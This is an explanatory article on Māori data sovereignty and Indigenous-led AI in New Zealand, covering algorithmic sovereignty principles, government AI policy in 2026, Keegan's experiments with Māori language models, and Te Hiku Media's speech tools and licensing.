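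The question of control had already come up in 2013, when a team used the *Te Ara Tika* ethics guidelines, which Hudson co-wrote, to assess a proposed model for identifying newborns at high risk of maltreatment. The team left out the guidelines' highest standard, Māori governance and control, as "unobtainable" because a government department would run the model. Cindy Blackstock, who works on First Nations child welfare in Canada, responded that Māori self-determination and consent had to inform any such review. The minister stopped a proposed study of the model in 2015. West and colleagues agree with Blackstock and argue that consultation is not enough in systems with a long record of harming Māori. If a department can rule out the highest standard because it runs the system, that standard will never apply to the government's own systems.

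### From principles to practice

In July 2025, O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues turned the principles into advice for developers in *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems*. Tikanga in Technology funded this paper too, and again Hudson is not an author. Under these guidelines, teams should agree on their own principles, engage early with the people most affected, and write down the system's intended purpose and what else others could use it for. They should also consider collective privacy, document their assumptions, test results against a baseline and give people a way to report problems. Open-source methods can make an algorithm more transparent, but developers shouldn't expect Indigenous people to donate their technology or resources. The tenth guideline is to build the capacity of individuals and groups.

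Much of this is good engineering practice in any country, which should make it easier to adopt. O'Neale and colleagues do not discuss prisons, but Corrections could follow their advice on testing by comparing how often a score wrongly marks Māori and non-Māori as high risk, and repeating the comparison whenever it changes the score's weights. The guidelines do not cover refusing an algorithm. O'Neale and colleagues assume that organisations will keep commissioning algorithms and set aside the question of whether some should exist at all. A community would need to consider that question before it could consent.

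A shortage of reviewers could undermine all these proposals. O'Neale and colleagues concede that engagement, transparency and problem reporting depend on the partners' capacity to take part. If every agency consulted the same few Māori data scientists, those scientists would have little time to examine any system properly. A participant in the 2020 wānanga pointed out that training more people takes a long time and the systems are arriving now. The wānanga also discussed stricter rules for riskier systems, much as large buildings must meet more rules than small ones. That could let reviewers focus on prison scores and leave routine software alone. O'Neale and colleagues add that consultation must not become a way to make communities responsible for the consequences.

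Adoption is still voluntary. Kiri West, lead author of the 2020 report, found in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) that the use of Māori data frameworks, including the algorithm principles, depends largely on the discretion of the organisations that control the data. West also cites an audit of the government's COVID Tracer app against 24 criteria for Māori data governance. The app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. The audit used a related framework for data rather than the algorithm principles, but it shows that outsiders can check a system against Māori standards, although those standards don't oblige an agency to fix the problems found.

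### New Zealand policy in late 2026

The government has not made these rules binding. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which publishes the national AI strategy, describes the approach as "light-touch and principles-based" in *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*. When the strategy came out, the minister, Shane Reti, said New Zealanders would need to "give social licence to AI use", Inside Government reported. He said the government would manage risks with existing law on privacy, consumer protection and human rights. In 2020, West and colleagues had criticised reliance on both social licence and individual privacy law.

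Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) argue in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* that laws promoting good government already enforce best practice in the state's AI systems, and that the main need is to streamline the guidance. This approach could help a prisoner challenge a careless decision, but it would not give an iwi authority over the score. Andrew Lensen has nonetheless criticised AI policy more broadly, saying in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* that New Zealand "continues to fall behind on regulation".

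Agencies are meanwhile expanding their use of AI. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported on 4 December that MBIE had dropped work on an AI policy in March, apparently one for its own staff. That same month, it received a recommendation to use AI "across all common processes". Staff asked for input on the policy had raised concerns about Māori data sovereignty, but MBIE didn't tell them it had abandoned the work. MBIE had also funded research on that subject through Tikanga in Technology. The Ministry for Regulation has been more careful, issuing new guidance for regulators on keeping AI use accountable and transparent, according to Digital Watch's *New Zealand issues AI guidance for regulators*.

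Policy could still change after the general election of 7 November 2026. The governing coalition fell short of a majority and needs the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The parties were still negotiating on 6 December, according to The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026).

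The opposition Labour Party had promised an AI office and an online safety regulator, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). The party's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* also lists iwi and Māori among the interests to protect, and commits to accountable AI in government decisions that affect people's lives. Labour is not part of the reported talks, so these plans are unlikely to become government policy unless the talks fail.

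## How Indigenous communities can lead AI without building all of it

While the rules for government algorithms remain voluntary, Māori can gain some control over AI by building systems themselves, changing existing ones or refusing to use them. Hudson's main account of this work is his July 2026 article with Maria Sapignoli, an anthropologist at the University of Milan. Sapignoli and Hudson think Indigenous communities can lead AI projects even when the projects depend on models, chips and cloud services that others own, but they worry about this dependence.

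### What counts as Indigenous-led AI

They define Indigenous-led AI as projects in which Indigenous people "play key roles in designing, governing, appropriating, or contesting AI systems" according to collective priorities. The definition depends on who makes the decisions, so a tribal radio station that trains a speech model with American software can qualify, but a foreign company's chatbot does not qualify just because it writes good Māori. The definition is also very broad. Because contesting a system counts, an iwi that campaigned against a prison risk score would be leading AI in this sense even if the prisons kept using the score.

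The article combines ethnography, interviews and documents with Hudson's own experience. Sapignoli, who is not Indigenous, did fieldwork in New Zealand in 2022 and 2023, attending workshops and talking with AI practitioners and Indigenous experts. Most of the first-hand evidence is about Tikanga in Technology, the programme Hudson led. For the other projects, the authors relied on documents, public events and Hudson's professional contacts.

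Sapignoli and Hudson describe four "trajectories", which they call utilising, adapting, decolonising and indigenising AI. Suppose an iwi wants software to transcribe its meetings. Utilising covers both using a commercial product as it comes and deciding against it. Adapting would mean retraining an existing model on recordings of the iwi's own dialect. To decolonise the software, the iwi would challenge whoever controls it, for instance by asking whose recordings the company took and who profits from them. To indigenise it, the iwi would start from its own ideas about speech and knowledge. It might decide that nobody should write down certain speeches, and design the system around that rule.

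Decolonising is therefore mainly about power and ownership, and indigenising about design. An iwi could win ownership of an ordinary transcription system without changing how it works. A company could build tikanga into a product it alone owns, but Sapignoli and Hudson presumably wouldn't call this indigenising, because they say a community's priorities must guide the process. They don't treat the four as stages, and one project can follow several at once.

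The most ambitious indigenising work began in 2019 at workshops in Honolulu, where people from fourteen communities, including Māori, Lakota and Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiians), asked what AI might have become if its inventors had started from Indigenous ways of knowing. The resulting *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper, edited by Jason Edward Lewis in 2020, sets out seven principles and emphasises partnership with local communities, accountability and reciprocity. One contributor, the Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis, suggests treating AI as possible kin. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, argues that a relationship with AI also requires an ethical relationship with the land that supplies its minerals.

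In 2024, Lewis and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga launched Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme to broaden what researchers mean by intelligence. Its groups work with communities in New Zealand, Australia, the Pacific, North America and Africa. Sapignoli and Hudson describe the questions, meetings and relationships it has produced so far, but no working AI system.

### What Tikanga in Technology did

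Tikanga in Technology had one team for decolonising AI and another for indigenising it. The first produced the algorithmic sovereignty principles. Te Taka Keegan led the second, which included Whaanga. Kevin Shedlock and Petera Hudson worked out ways to bring cultural protocols into software development, and in a 2024 doctoral thesis Petera Hudson identified 21 elements of Māori knowledge and protocol that could inform culturally sensitive algorithms. Petera Hudson is a different researcher from Maui Hudson, though the article's short citations give only the surname.

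In August 2022, the programme and the university's AI Institute hosted a two-day Māori AI wānanga for about 80 people, including iwi members and Māori researchers. They discussed how AI works, how to decolonise algorithms, how more Māori could take part and where AI in New Zealand should head. Keegan wanted to "shape the AI that's already happening", and for Māori to gain ownership of existing data about them and eventually collect their own, according to the University of Waikato's *Wānanga works to carve a pathway for Māori Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

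The programme's wānanga followed Māori protocol, opening with prayer and formal greetings. Participants introduced themselves through their ancestral connections and shared food. Sapignoli and Hudson say this drew in community members who would otherwise have hesitated to join a technical discussion. That seems plausible, but they do not quote any of these participants or compare attendance with other meetings.

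There is somewhat better evidence that the setting affects what people talk about. Another research team held three gatherings in 2020. At the one in a campus meeting room, people discussed AI's risks and benefits. At the other two, held during a kava ceremony and the restoration of a carved post, participants asked where AI came from and whether any atua (gods) were associated with it. Three meetings are too few to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of who came, but an ordinary consultation would probably never have reached those questions.

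The programme set out partly to find new approaches to technology but ended up adapting existing systems instead of developing entirely new models. Sapignoli and Hudson write that indigenising technology came to mean asserting authority over "as many parts of the AI chain as possible". For example, an iwi might control the recordings, consent forms, testing and terms of use while someone else makes the chips.

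### Keegan's tests of language models

*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* (Keegan, 2025) helps explain the change of plan. It describes how Keegan's team tried to get a computer to converse in Māori, testing publicly available models dating from about 2019 to 2024. The team kept the data and nearly all the work on consumer-grade graphics cards at the Hamilton campus so that nothing had to go to an overseas data centre.

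They first tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material. They used Māori Wikipedia articles, theses, government documents, old newspapers and parliamentary debates. Because they had no good set of questions and answers in Māori, they also translated part of an English set with Google Translate. A native speaker judged such translations poor, and a separate classifier could tell them from authentic Māori with about 98% accuracy.

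The results were bad. One translation model could not handle macrons, the marks for long vowels, and output "tngata" for *tāngata* (people). A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 produced Māori text saying that the governments of India and Asia had made the Treaty of Waitangi. Another model translated questions instead of answering them.

The team then tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits a document into passages, finds those most similar to a user's question and gives them to an unmodified model to use in writing an answer. The team loaded a Māori text on traditional navigation, and later an academic article in Māori, and told the models to answer in Māori using only the passages provided.

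Most models output some form of "I don't know", repeated the question or produced nonsense. The search software may be part of the reason, because it relied on a model built for more common languages and might have fetched the wrong passages. Mistral NeMo, a mid-sized model from Mistral and Nvidia, did best. Keegan's report describes its answers as reasonable, but only one of the three printed in the report clearly matches the expected answer.

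These tests were exploratory, and the team judged the models mostly by reading sample outputs. The published report still contains a drafting note in which someone asks Keegan what one model's answers are like. Its closing summary lists NeMo's accuracy as 82%, but no measurement described in the report would produce that figure.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, was much better. Its largest version transcribed Māori so well that the team did not try to improve it. This complicates the sovereignty argument, because Papa Reo had objected to how OpenAI obtained Whisper's Māori recordings. Running Whisper on campus keeps new recordings from OpenAI but does not resolve that objection.

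Sapignoli and Hudson make Keegan's work sound more successful than his report does. They say he adapted the prompt engineering techniques (ways of wording instructions) needed to get more accurate and culturally appropriate answers, while his report lists prompt engineering under future work. Keegan may have made progress that the report leaves out, but the article also omits the nonsense answers.

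Hudson was helping to assess a programme he had led, which can cause this sort of problem. The article is open about his role, which also gave him access to conversations an outsider might never have heard. Sapignoli had some distance from the programme, but her fieldwork ended in 2023, two years before the programme did. An independent evaluator could have asked participants what they had gained, and perhaps also spoken to people who stayed away.

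### Borrowing a model and keeping the documents

Keegan concluded that building a wholly Māori generative model would cost too much. For comparison, his report cites Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those chips would cost $400 million to $480 million, excluding electricity and staff. A useful Māori model could be far smaller. But Meta also used more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Keegan's team struggled to find enough good Māori text even for fine-tuning.

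The alternative is to let a general model draw on collections of Māori knowledge in what Sapignoli and Hudson call "sovereign digital repositories". They do not describe the system in detail, but retrieval would be one way to build it. An iwi could store its accounts of local fishing grounds on its own computer. When someone asked a question, the software would check what that person had permission to see, find the relevant passages and pass only those to the model. A child might get an answer drawn from public stories, while a fisheries manager whom the iwi trusts could get answers about particular reefs.

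Under this arrangement, the iwi's documents never become part of the model. If the iwi withdraws one, later answers can't draw on it, and nobody has to retrain the model. But the iwi would also need to control where the model runs. If it used a company's online chatbot, every question would send some of the iwi's knowledge to that company.

Keegan's poor results with retrieval don't rule this out, because the models he tested are now old. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, Winkless (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now answer fluently in standard Māori. A better model would probably make a Māori repository more useful, but its fluency would come from text and audio that Winkless reports companies scraped from Māori communities and academics without permission.

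### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north, has built much more of its own technology. It chose a narrower task, speech recognition, and already had an archive of native speakers going back to 1990. In the Kōrero Māori campaign, about 2,500 people read out more than 200,000 phrases in ten days, which gave the station 300 hours of labelled speech (recordings paired with the correct text). Volunteers knew whom they were helping and why, which probably made them easier to recruit.

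The station used this speech to build a recognition model and Kaituhi, an online transcription service. It has also made a synthetic voice and a pronunciation app called Rongo. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project, which criticised Whisper, aims to help other small language communities build similar tools.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station improved its recognition model. As the team changed the model's design and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%.

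The team considered more than the error rate when deciding whether to release a new version. One version scored better but had trouble with the northern dialect, in which speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". It sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The language specialists treated this as a reason not to release it. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had made the model worse at the dialect, and they fixed the problem by adding more regional Māori speech and synthetic recordings that switched between languages. A company watching only the average score might well have released the faulty version, leaving the local iwi with a worse product.

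Te Hiku also decides who may use its tools. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) License requires people to use the data for the benefit of Māori. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that anyone who wants to connect software to Papa Reo must sign a legally binding agreement. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Contributors keep ownership of their data, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025).

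The agreement is stronger than a provenance label because a user who breaks it has broken a contract. Te Hiku can insist on a signature because it controls access to the service. But its leverage is limited, since a developer who dislikes the terms can download Whisper for free. The phrase "the benefit of Māori" is also open to interpretation. A bank might say a Māori voice assistant helps its Māori customers, while Te Hiku might think it mainly helps the bank.

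### How much dependence is too much

Even Te Hiku does not control all the software and funding it relies on. It built its first recogniser with software from Mozilla and later moved to software from Nvidia. Mahelona (2022) says in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a Treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research. Papa Reo has seven years of funding from MBIE, the ministry behind the government's light-touch AI strategy. Sapignoli and Hudson point out that funders often require Indigenous communities to fit their plans into outside frameworks.

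The two authors fear that institutions will recognise Indigenous AI while leaving the underlying systems "largely intact". Google Maps may be a mild example. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how the app pronounces Māori place names. The better pronunciation is worth having, but Google still owns the app and could change the voice later.

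Communities can escape some kinds of dependence more easily than others. Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng recently built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, partly because Te Hiku's voice has a distinctly northern dialect. They used less than eight hours of recordings from one consenting speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell her real voice from the synthetic one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voice runs offline on open-source software, so no supplier can switch it off.

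Google paid for some of this work with an unconditional gift that gave it no ownership. Keegan was grateful but said "we can't rely on a large international company to come and save our language", according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). He wants guardianship of the voice to pass to the three iwi Katipa belongs to, and was still discussing this with them in May 2026. A Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing power. After that, the iwi may have to pay for these themselves, or the online service could close even though they have the right to run it.

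Indigenous-owned computing centres might help with this. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wants a network of small centres running on renewable energy. Sapignoli and Hudson describe a similar proposal by the geneticist Keolu Fox for tribal lands in the United States. Owning the building would give a community control over access and storage, though it would still have to buy the chips from someone else.

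Keegan now hopes to go beyond voices and help individual iwi develop their own language models, such as one for Maniapoto and another for Tūhoe. Each iwi would own its model and train it on its own people's speech. But a single iwi has even less text and speech than Māori as a whole, so these models would probably have to start from one that somebody else has trained.
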